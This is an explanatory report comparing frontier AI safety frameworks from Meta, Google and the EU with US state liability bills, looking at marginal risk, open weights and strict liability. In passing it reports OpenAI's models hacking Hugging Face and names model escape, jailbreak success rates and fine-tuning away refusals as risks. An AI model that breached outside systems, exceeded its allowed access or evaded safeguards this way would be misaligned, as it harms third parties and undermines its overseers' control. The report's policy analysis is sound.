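Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026 version) covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The framework replaced Meta's Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), which covered only the weapons and cyberattacks.

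### From threat scenarios to a decision

Meta starts with outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill. It then works out threat scenarios, or chains of events that might lead to those outcomes. In one scenario, a small group of fairly unskilled people learns enough science to complete a complex laboratory procedure.

For each new frontier model, Meta's staff write down the abilities they expect, the intended uses, the anticipated benefits and the planned form of release. They also choose a reference class of comparable models, including other companies', and test those. They usually test the new model before adding safeguards. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, use the results to assign a risk level. Once the safeguards are in place, Meta assesses the remaining risk. The executives can then approve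 the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

| Risk level | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk: stop development | Development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk: develop with safeguards, and release only if they bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
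| High | The model gives significant help with a scenario but doesn't enable it: do not release | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario: release only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | No significant help: release | No substantial contribution: release |

The new responses differ less from the 2025 ones than their much more permissive wording suggests. In 2025 Meta already planned to add safeguards to a High model until its risk was moderate, and it could presumably have released the model after that.

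The change to the test itself matters more. Under the 2025 test, a model "uniquely" enabled a threat scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, objected that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear. Read literally, the test missed cases where two companies' models could each guide the same attack, because neither model was unique and so neither was Critical. In 2026 Meta made "substantially contribute" its main standard, meaning that the model is a material factor in the outcome. Two models can both meet this standard. The older phrase remains in only one part of the definition of Critical.

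How well this protects the public depends on what counts as moderate. In Meta's example of a standard for biological risk, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on one set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers try to trick it. At that minimum, someone who tried three independent tricks on the same question would get at least one harmful answer about 94% of the time. Meta says it may set a higher standard for more dangerous models, and a single harmful answer isn't enough to make a weapon. But a jury might be surprised that a model with this score could count as having moderate residual risk.

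### Where benefits may be weighed

Under its 2025 framework, Meta would consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release a model below the Critical level. Meta also promised not to release a model rated High, so benefits could affect how it developed such a model but could not justify releasing it as it was. Benefits could affect both development and release only for a model rated Moderate.

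The 2026 version drops the sentence about the Critical level. It keeps a section on benefits, in nearly the same words, but doesn't tie them to any level. The rules for High and Critical models make no exception for usefulness, so on paper Meta still can't release such a model by arguing that its benefits outweigh a high residual risk. Meta can properly consider benefits when deciding whether to release a model of moderate risk, and when choosing safeguards, because it wants to reduce risk without losing what makes the model useful.

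An optimistic view of a model's benefits could also easily affect a close decision about its risk level, though less visibly. Meta may continue developing a Critical model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but it doesn't define "acceptable" in that rule. The executives who decide whether a contribution is substantial also work for a company that has listed the anticipated benefits since the start of the project.

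Criminal law has no such cut-off. The surgeon in the *Model Penal Code* example may take a very large risk for a good enough reason, whereas Meta's rule would forbid the equivalent release. For smaller risks, Meta's approach is less demanding than a court's might be, because criminal law still requires a justification for a moderate risk of mass death. Meta does not say how large the benefits must be, and it admits that measuring them is an "imperfect science". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high. That is a good reason not to trust a precise total, but any company that justifies a risk by its benefits is already weighing one against the other. Meta may still prefer to keep the comparison vague, since jurors in experiments punished companies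 that put figures on theirs.

### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds, so it depends on what the company compares the release with. Suppose that without any capable AI models, the chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people is 1 in 1,000 a year. Releasing either of two equally capable models alone would raise it to 11 in 1,000, and releasing both would raise it to 12 in 1,000.

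| Comparison | Added risk per year | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Our model, when the rival's is already available | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Our model, in a world with neither | 10 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Both models, in a world with neither | 11 in 1,000 | 110 |

The same model looks ten times as dangerous in the second row as in the first. If each company treats the other's model as part of the background, each accepts responsibility for 10 expected deaths a year. Together they account for 20 of the 110, which leaves 90 that neither company accepts responsibility for.

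Companies don't agree on a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that they compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Citing earlier work by Alaga and Chen, the researchers warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk rises without anyone noticing because each comparison starts from a more dangerous world.

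Suppose twelve companies each release two models a year, and each model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the annual chance of the attack. If every release uses its full allowance, the chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 25 in 1,000 within a year, even though every company has followed its rule.

European transport regulators also use a relative standard, under which a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. This works better for trains than for AI models, because a passenger on a new train faces only that train's risks. A new AI model adds to those already available, and an attacker can use whichever is most helpful.

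A fixed baseline prevents the drift. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its biological threshold, and Meta has moved toward a fixed baseline too. Both of Meta's frameworks cover only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people could not already achieve with existing tools. Under the 2025 wording, an attack could have dropped out of the framework once a rival's model made it possible. The 2026 wording prevents this by using a baseline of what people could do with existing tools but without general-purpose AI.

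However, Meta also describes experiments that compare people using its model with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If those models are dangerous, the experiment could find almost no added risk from an equally dangerous new one. Meta would do better to also report a comparison with a control group that has no AI models. The difference between the two results would show how much of Meta's case for release depends on the models competitors have already released.

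### When equal tools are already free

The best argument for the rival's baseline is that if attackers can download an equally good model, a company that refuses to release its own gives up the benefits and protects nobody. A fixed baseline does not avoid this problem, because by 2030 a company that still compared its models with the tools of 2021 might be withholding something that every attacker already had.

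The argument holds only if the other tool is equal and free, so a company with the most capable model in a dangerous field can't use it. A competitor's model with strong filters isn't a substitute for one without them, and a model that needs expensive hardware isn't free to most people. The competitor might also withdraw its model or improve its safeguards, and either step would be less useful if a second company had released a similar model. If the competitor is only expected to release something soon, withholding the model still gains time, which was the purpose of Anthropic's nine-week head start for defenders.

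Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also compares a model with those already available. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, sets Critical Capability Levels, which are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a way the company can foresee. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for less severe dangers. When a model reaches either kind of level for misuse, Google considers what other public models can do, along with how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often similar harm has happened. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. OpenAI may also lower its requirements because of a competitor, but it promises to announce this publicly first.

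Google also acknowledges that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. This is a good argument for common rules but a weaker reason for one company to go ahead without those safeguards.

Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, is an example of how Google uses its thresholds. Cybersecurity defenders got the model first, at the end of September (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). About two weeks later, Google announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both kinds of level and separately tests whether users can get around the safeguards. It found no significant acceleration of AI research overall, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

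OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling comparable models, but those models had safeguards, so Google could not have cited them to excuse weak safeguards of its own. Outsiders would find it hard to check how much such comparisons influenced any Google release. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concluded that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

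### Releasing the weights

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can add filters, ban users or switch the model off. It can't do any of this to copies that people have downloaded after a release of the weights. Users can also train their copies further so that they stop refusing requests. Meta therefore assumes that attackers will retrain an open model, and it plans to do its own training on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable the model could become.

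That estimate may still be too low. Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company put into testing it. They can also combine an old model with tools that did not exist when the company released it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model will prove dangerous enough to cause 1,000 deaths a year. If the company only sells access to the model, notices the danger after a month and withdraws it, the expected loss is about 8 lives. If the weights are public and stay useful to attackers for five years, the expected loss is 500 lives. Because the same mistake can cause far more deaths when the weights are public, a careful developer should want much stronger evidence before releasing weights than before selling access.

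The benefits are lasting too. A hospital that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that the supplier will withdraw it. Meta also argues that open models let independent researchers inspect them. But a company could still provide some of these benefits if it sold access for six months, watched for misuse and then published the weights. It would need a good reason not to do this, because a jury would probably ask whether a less dangerous course was available.

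Google counts the benefits of open weights more directly than Meta does. It normally requires security that prevents theft of a dangerous model's weights, but it accepts their open release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The risk of misuse must still be acceptable, although Google may consider other public models when judging this. Each open release lowers the apparent marginal risk of every later one, and withdrawing the model cannot reverse this.

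### "Others would have done it anyway"

In court, this argument could be about causation or justification. Causation concerns a harm that has already happened, and the usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Meta's old definition of "uniquely enabling" was close to this test. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Burrage had sold him, and experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The Supreme Court held that contributing to the death was not enough for the longer sentence prosecutors wanted. Prosecutors could have the same difficulty if an attacker used several models and any of them might have been enough on its own.

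Civil courts have been more flexible. When two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, many courts hold the person who started one of them liable, because otherwise everyone responsible could escape liability. The test in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* is whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and that wording is much closer to Meta's new wording.

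But both fires reached the house, whereas the attacker never used the rival model. A murderer can't defend himself by saying that another killer was waiting outside. A developer has a somewhat better argument, because it supplied a tool and the attacker might have chosen another. The claimant would then have to persuade the jury that a refusal would have stopped the attack, delayed it or made it less deadly.

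A company has to justify its decision to release a model even if nobody has died. Other available models can properly reduce the risk it has to justify, but they also reduce the benefits of the release, because scientists can use a rival's model as easily as attackers can.

Suppose that, of the two models in the table, ours would save 200 lives a year through medical research if it were the only one, but only 5 if the rival's were already available. It saves 200 lives and causes 100 deaths if released alone, but saves 5 and causes 10 if released second. The first release might be justified and the second is not, even though the second adds only a tenth of the risk. A company can hide this by comparing the 10 deaths from the second release with the 200 lives the model would save if it were the only one.

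A company might also argue that everyone in the industry takes the same risk. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most owners didn't supply them. Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. That case concerned negligence. Common practice would be a better defense against a charge of recklessness, though it wouldn't help much if the company had set the practice itself. For example, a developer that published dangerous weights last year can't fairly argue that this year's release adds little risk because those weights are already available.

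## Illinois's two bills and the choice between recklessness, reasonable care and strict liability

A developer's chances in court depend heavily on whether the people it harmed must prove recklessness or only negligence. Illinois legislators considered two bills in 2026. SB 3444 would have protected developers from paying for the worst disasters unless they had been at least reckless. SB 315, which became law, requires developers to publish their safety plans, report incidents and hire outside auditors, and it doesn't restrict victims' lawsuits.

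### The shield in SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on 4 February. It would have freed a developer from liability for any "critical harm" that the developer did not "intentionally or recklessly" cause. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release.

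A critical harm was the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A cyberattack that people directed with a model's help did not count, so its victims could still have sued for negligence.

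The shield therefore took effect once 100 people had been killed or seriously injured. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps someone kill 99 people with nerve gas. Their families could sue the developer for negligence. If the gas also seriously injured one more person, nobody could recover damages from the developer without proving recklessness or intent. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, and the fear of it is one reason to be careful. Both points weaken a possible defense of the bill, that damages on this scale would bankrupt a developer and that insurers won't cover them.

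Recklessness now matters mainly for punitive damages, but SB 3444 would have made it a condition of ordinary compensation too. The bill did not define "recklessly", but a court might have borrowed the definition in Illinois's criminal code, which is nearly the same as the *Model Penal Code*'s. The bill left open whether plaintiffs had to prove recklessness or the developer had to disprove it. The burden of proof could have decided many cases, because most of the evidence about what a company knew is in the company's own files.

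The developer chose the tests, thresholds and safeguards that the protocol had to summarise. Following the protocol would have both helped the developer earn the shield and been evidence that it had not grossly departed from what careful companies do. The duty to follow the protocol ended at release. A developer that neglected its promised monitoring afterwards could have lost the shield only if the neglect was reckless.

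The bill also included shortcuts. A developer needed no new protocol or report if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Such a developer would count as having complied with the whole subsection that contained the shield, including the recklessness condition, so on a literal reading this shortcut protected even a reckless developer. A court would probably have resisted that reading, but nothing in the bill ruled it out.

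### How OpenAI and Anthropic lined up

OpenAI backed SB 3444, arguing that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish a safety and child-protection plan and make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The text of SB 3261 published by the Illinois General Assembly also contained a finding that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

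Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that SB 3444 set the bar very low, because a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter when its activities are highly dangerous. Lior also thought intent would be very hard to prove. That is true, but recklessness requires only awareness of the risk, and frontier developers write a great deal about the dangers they are aware of, so the bar was somewhat higher than Lior suggested. But a company that had rated a model's risk as low would have argued that it never knew of a substantial one, and courts disagree about that defence.

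By May, OpenAI's position seemed to be shifting. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that the company had noticed where AI legislation was heading. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315 before it passed the legislature in May. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI called the emerging approach "reverse federalism" because matching state laws could serve as a national standard in practice.

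This was a real change of strategy, but it did not require OpenAI to give up the idea behind SB 3444. A company can support published safety plans and still want protection from lawsuits, and SB 315 did not change the law on lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about how much outside scrutiny the states should require. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

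### What SB 315 requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

| | SB 3444 (proposed) | SB 315 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, or at a computing cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
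| Size of harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| Developer's duties | Publish a protocol and a report, in return for the shield | Publish a framework and follow it, report on new models and serious incidents, and hire an auditor every year |
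| Penalty for failure | Loss of the shield | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Victims' lawsuits | Barred unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | Unaffected |

Under SB 315, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Neither "material" nor "substantial" has a numerical threshold. The definition doesn't ask whether the risk was worth taking, so a model's benefits don't affect whether the law applies.

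The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the full report while it offers a frontier model and for five years afterward.

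The audit mainly checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. A developer with weak thresholds could therefore pass, while one that promised more and fell slightly short could fail. Independent auditors make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but they don't decide whether the risk of a release is acceptable.

The fines are small too. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe these duties, so a release could easily earn more than the fine. But the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, or prove causation or what the executives were thinking. The documents could also be used in a later lawsuit, because the engrossed bill preserves all remedies under other laws. If an auditor warned that the developer was skipping its own tests and a model later caused a disaster, the warning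 would be strong evidence for the victims' families.

### Information that is already public

The most important exclusion from SB 315's definition of catastrophic risk covers information a model provides that people can already get in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). California and New York also exclude public information, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

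If a model repeats a textbook's account of how anthrax spreads, the developer has added little to the danger. But the exclusion is narrower than it sounds. When a model explains why a novice's experiment failed, its advice isn't in any textbook, even if every fact in it is public. The exclusion also doesn't cover things a model does itself, such as breaking into a computer network.

The Illinois wording also settles part of the argument about baselines for marginal risk. A developer can't exclude a danger from the definition by showing that a competitor's chatbot would have given the same answer, because that chatbot also runs on a foundation model. However, people often post chatbots' answers on ordinary websites, and the bill doesn't clearly prevent a developer from arguing that a dangerous answer became public this way. Legislators could close the gap by not treating information that originally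 came from a model as public.

The exclusion limits only the duties in the statute. In a negligence suit, a jury could still consider whether the model made public information much easier to find and use.

### What California and New York gave up

California nearly adopted a general duty of care in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought regulating models by their size and cost could give the public a false sense of security.

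An "unreasonable" risk is easier to prove than a "substantial and unjustifiable" one because ordinary negligence is enough. The model's benefits still count, since a risk that is reasonable for a valuable medical model may be unreasonable for a trivial one.

New York's legislature included a similar ban in the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was proposing to replace the Act's text with the language of California's SB 53. SB 53 has no such ban, and Davis Wright Tremaine mentions none when comparing the duties in the three states' current laws, so RAISE no longer seems to include it. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its fines match those in Illinois.

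Developers still owe a duty of care under ordinary negligence law. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, negligence is the only kind of civil liability for accidental harm that clearly applies to them. California and New York gave up mainly the power to enforce such a duty before anyone got hurt. Negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses, so a cyberattack that emptied a million bank accounts might leave many victims with no claim against the developer.

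Ramakrishnan notes that California's legislature included a finding about due care when it passed SB 53. The finding imposes no duty, but a claimant could quote it against a developer that argued it owed the public nothing beyond disclosure.

There is little enforcement to learn from so far. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, and California's had been in force for less than a year when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out assessments it had promised. California's law had already proved narrow in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident triggered none of the law's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Illinois's similar definitions would probably not have covered it either, since most of them require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic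 scale.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Constantin reports that no other major AI company had called for changes to the law. The proposal closely fits the Hugging Face breach and would fill a gap, but it doesn't address who pays for the damage.

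Congress has not passed any of the main federal bills. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* discussed one from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. By December there were three leading proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to the same newsletter's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, so officials would judge the risk before a jury could. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The White House has meanwhile ordered frontier companies to disclose known incidents of models acting on their own (Kahn 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*).

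### Strict liability for catastrophes

The owner of a tiger generally has to pay if it mauls someone, however good the cage was. Courts apply the same rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, which can send debris into a neighbour's house even when everyone is careful. The label doesn't make blasting illegal, but the blaster has to pay for the damage.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that frontier AI is ultrahazardous because safeguards can reduce but not remove the danger to other people's computer systems. His main example is OpenAI's breaches. OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. Under strict liability, a judge would not have to decipher the latest safety research to decide whether OpenAI had been careful enough.

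Courts would have to extend the existing rule considerably to reach this result. Porcaro concedes that they have traditionally applied it to physical harm, whereas Hugging Face lost data. Ramakrishnan adds that courts usually refuse to apply it to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Selling a gun, for example, doesn't count as abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from misuse. Courts are also reluctant to apply the rule to common activities, so developers would be less likely to face strict liability as powerful models spread.

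A legislature could avoid these obstacles by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, does this for "catastrophic harm". The term covers 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer would have to pay for such harm even if it had been careful and nobody could have predicted what the model did.

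SB 3444 and the model bill both change the rules at 100 deaths or $1 billion. At that point, SB 3444 would have excused even a careless developer, while the model bill would require even a careful one to pay.

The model bill also counts deaths over any twelve months if one developer's models caused them, so 100 separate deaths among a billion users would amount to a catastrophe, which they don't under California's law. Anyone who suffered the harm could sue, and a developer could not use a contract to pass its liability to business customers. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and they would divide the cost among themselves.

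A company that published its weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any copy or modified version for five years. This liability fits the danger well, since the company can't recall the copies. But it would also make publishing a very capable model's weights extremely risky for the company, which is one of the downsides Kahn mentions.

### When the company can't pay

Strict liability does little to discourage a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. If damages are $10 million per death, the total is $1 trillion, and the expected cost is $100 million. But if the company could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected cost is $10 million, and it has no financial reason to care about the other $90 million.

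Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in his forthcoming article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* for strict liability, and for filling this gap with punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked something far worse. Suppose the same release also has a 1 in 100 chance of a minor accident that does $100 million of damage. If a court added $9 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the developer's expected cost would rise by $90 million, which is the missing amount.

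The idea is clever, and courts could use it to respond to a warning like the breach at Hugging Face, but it has serious practical problems. The $9 billion is 90 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards above nine times the actual damage will rarely be constitutional. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. And if the disaster came without a smaller accident first, no court would have had a chance to award the extra damages beforehand.

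Weil would also drop the usual requirement of malice or conscious disregard for punitive damages, because a developer can create a huge risk of uncollectable damages without being reckless. The Future of Life Institute's model bill has no punitive damages clause, so it leaves most of the gap open. The bill allows civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit when a model disrupts critical infrastructure, but a bankrupt company can't pay those either.

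### What each rule does with the benefits

A developer receives only part of the benefit its model creates. If a doctor uses the model to catch a rare disease, the developer might earn a few cents while the patient gains thirty years of life. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for all the harm its model causes, even though it receives only a share of the benefits. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability, especially for general-purpose models, which are likely to help many people who never pay for them. Negligence avoids the problem in principle, because benefits to strangers can help make a risk reasonable.

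Two hypothetical releases, a medical model and a novelty model, each carry an expected $100 million of harm of a kind that all the bills cover. The company earns $50 million from either release. Other people gain $250 million from the medical model but only $10 million from the novelty model. In both cases, no affordable precaution would reduce the harm, courts assess the facts correctly and the company can pay any damages.

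| Rule | Medical model | Novelty model |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for recklessness (SB 3444) | Pays nothing and releases | Probably pays nothing and releases |
| Reasonable care (negligence, SB 1047) | Pays nothing and releases | Would owe $100 million, so does not release |
| Strict liability (Future of Life Institute) | Would owe $100 million, so does not release | Would owe $100 million, so does not release |

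The novelty model does society more harm than good, but the company might not be found reckless because the imbalance isn't large enough to make the release a gross deviation. Strict liability stops both the novelty model and the medical one, although the medical model does far more good than harm. Only reasonable care gives the right result in both cases, stopping the novelty model and allowing the medical one.

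Disclosure laws such as SB 315 would not change any of these results. The company would have to publish the required documents however large a model's benefits were, but it could then release either model. A court would decide any negligence claim separately.

The example assumes that negligence law works perfectly. If claimants could prove their case only 40% of the time, the company would expect to pay $40 million in damages over the novelty model and earn $50 million, so it would release the model. Proving carelessness in the design of a frontier model could well be that hard. Weil also argues that courts tend to look for a particular precaution the developer missed. They may never consider whether the developer should have built the model at all, given how little anyone knows about making such models safe.

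Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence can be too difficult to prove. He suggests that if a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury should be free to infer negligence without further evidence. This would help much less when a model works as intended and a terrorist misuses it.

Supporters of strict liability also propose subsidising the benefits. Weil has suggested grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that helps other people. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than $50 million would make the medical model profitable to release. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not fix the incentives for individual answers. Suppose a user asks about the safe dose of a common drug. If the answer has a 1 in 10 million chance of contributing to a death, and damages would be $10 million, the company's expected cost is $1. The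 answer might be worth $2 to the user, but if the company earns only one cent from it, it will train the model to refuse. A company with a $50 million grant would do the same, unless the grant depended on the model answering such questions.

The reply is convincing for everyday harms, but the Future of Life Institute's bill mostly concerns catastrophes, and few useful answers carry a serious risk of killing 100 people at once. The company would also probably run out of money before it had paid for a disaster on that scale. It misses out on much of the benefit, but it would also escape much of the cost. If it would pay only a tenth of the damage, for example, it doesn't obviously need further protection from liability.

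The clause that adds up deaths over twelve months is harder to defend. A medical model with a billion users could save thousands of lives a year and still contribute to 100 deaths through reasonable but mistaken diagnoses. Under the model bill, the developer would owe nothing for 99 deaths but would be strictly liable for all 100 if one more person died, regardless of how many lives the medical model had saved. The legislature could keep strict liability for single disasters and leave scattered deaths to negligence, under which a jury could consider both the mistakes and the lives saved.

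The choice of rule also affects what companies write down. A claimant who has to prove negligence will search the developer's files, and Ramakrishnan notes that such searches have exposed dangerous conduct in other industries. But he worries that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating new risks. Under strict liability, a memo estimating the number of deaths would be much less damaging, since the developer would have to pay whether or not it had known of the risk. If courts then added punitive damages in proportion to the risk, as Weil proposes, the developer would again have a reason to keep its estimates low.

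## The European Union's test of acceptable systemic risk

Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a frontier model must assess and reduce the largest risks before they cause harm. Most developers have also agreed to release a model only if they find those risks acceptable, and to explain why to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. California and Illinois also require paperwork in advance, but neither state prohibits a company from releasing a model with unacceptable risks.

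The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the law, defines this as a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread widely. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The definition has no minimum number of deaths, so it could cover scattered deaths that California's law leaves out.

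Developers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The article doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) give a fuller procedure in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission.

### From a list of dangers to a release

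The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the procedure, which begins with identifying risks. A company must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs of a whole population. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't track harmful manipulation. A company must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

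It then analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model and working out how a disaster could happen. It must estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but a label such as "moderate" is enough. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too.

The company writes its acceptance criteria into its safety framework, which it must finalise at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. This is close to the compromise that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024, and Anderljung was one of the Code's vice-chairs. But the Code only requires a company to justify its tiers, not to derive them from a stated level of tolerable risk.

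The company must leave a safety margin when it applies the criteria, because the model may improve after testing, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and users may get round the safeguards. Suppose a model reaches a tier when it helps novices complete 50% of the steps towards a weapon, and a new model scores 40%. If scores in the company's past tests turned out to be 15 points too low, the new model's true score may be 55%, and the company should treat it as having reached the tier. The margin only has to be "appropriate", so the company chooses its size.

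The company may develop, sell or use the model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The company itself judges whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If it finds a risk unacceptable, or expects it to become unacceptable soon, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

The company also sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision in detail, explains the safety margin and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report is due by the day the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it sends the justification first. The release doesn't need the AI Office's approval, so the office will usually check the justification only after people have started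 using the model.

After release, the company must keep monitoring the model. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report every six months. It must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within 5 days, even if nobody is hurt.

### Benefits and competitors' models

The acceptance test doesn't mention benefits. Releasing a medical model that does far more good than harm might pass a negligence test, but under the Code its developer must first reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Benefits do appear in a recital about safeguards. The recital favours methods that reduce the danger of biological weapons without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in medicine.

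Benefits will probably affect the decision anyway. People accept the danger of cars because cars are useful, and executives deciding what is "acceptable" will be thinking about what their model can do for customers. The Code lists what they must consider "at least", so they may consider more. They would do better to state the benefits openly, as Anthropic promises to, because the AI Office can't easily challenge a judgement hidden in a company's choice of tiers.

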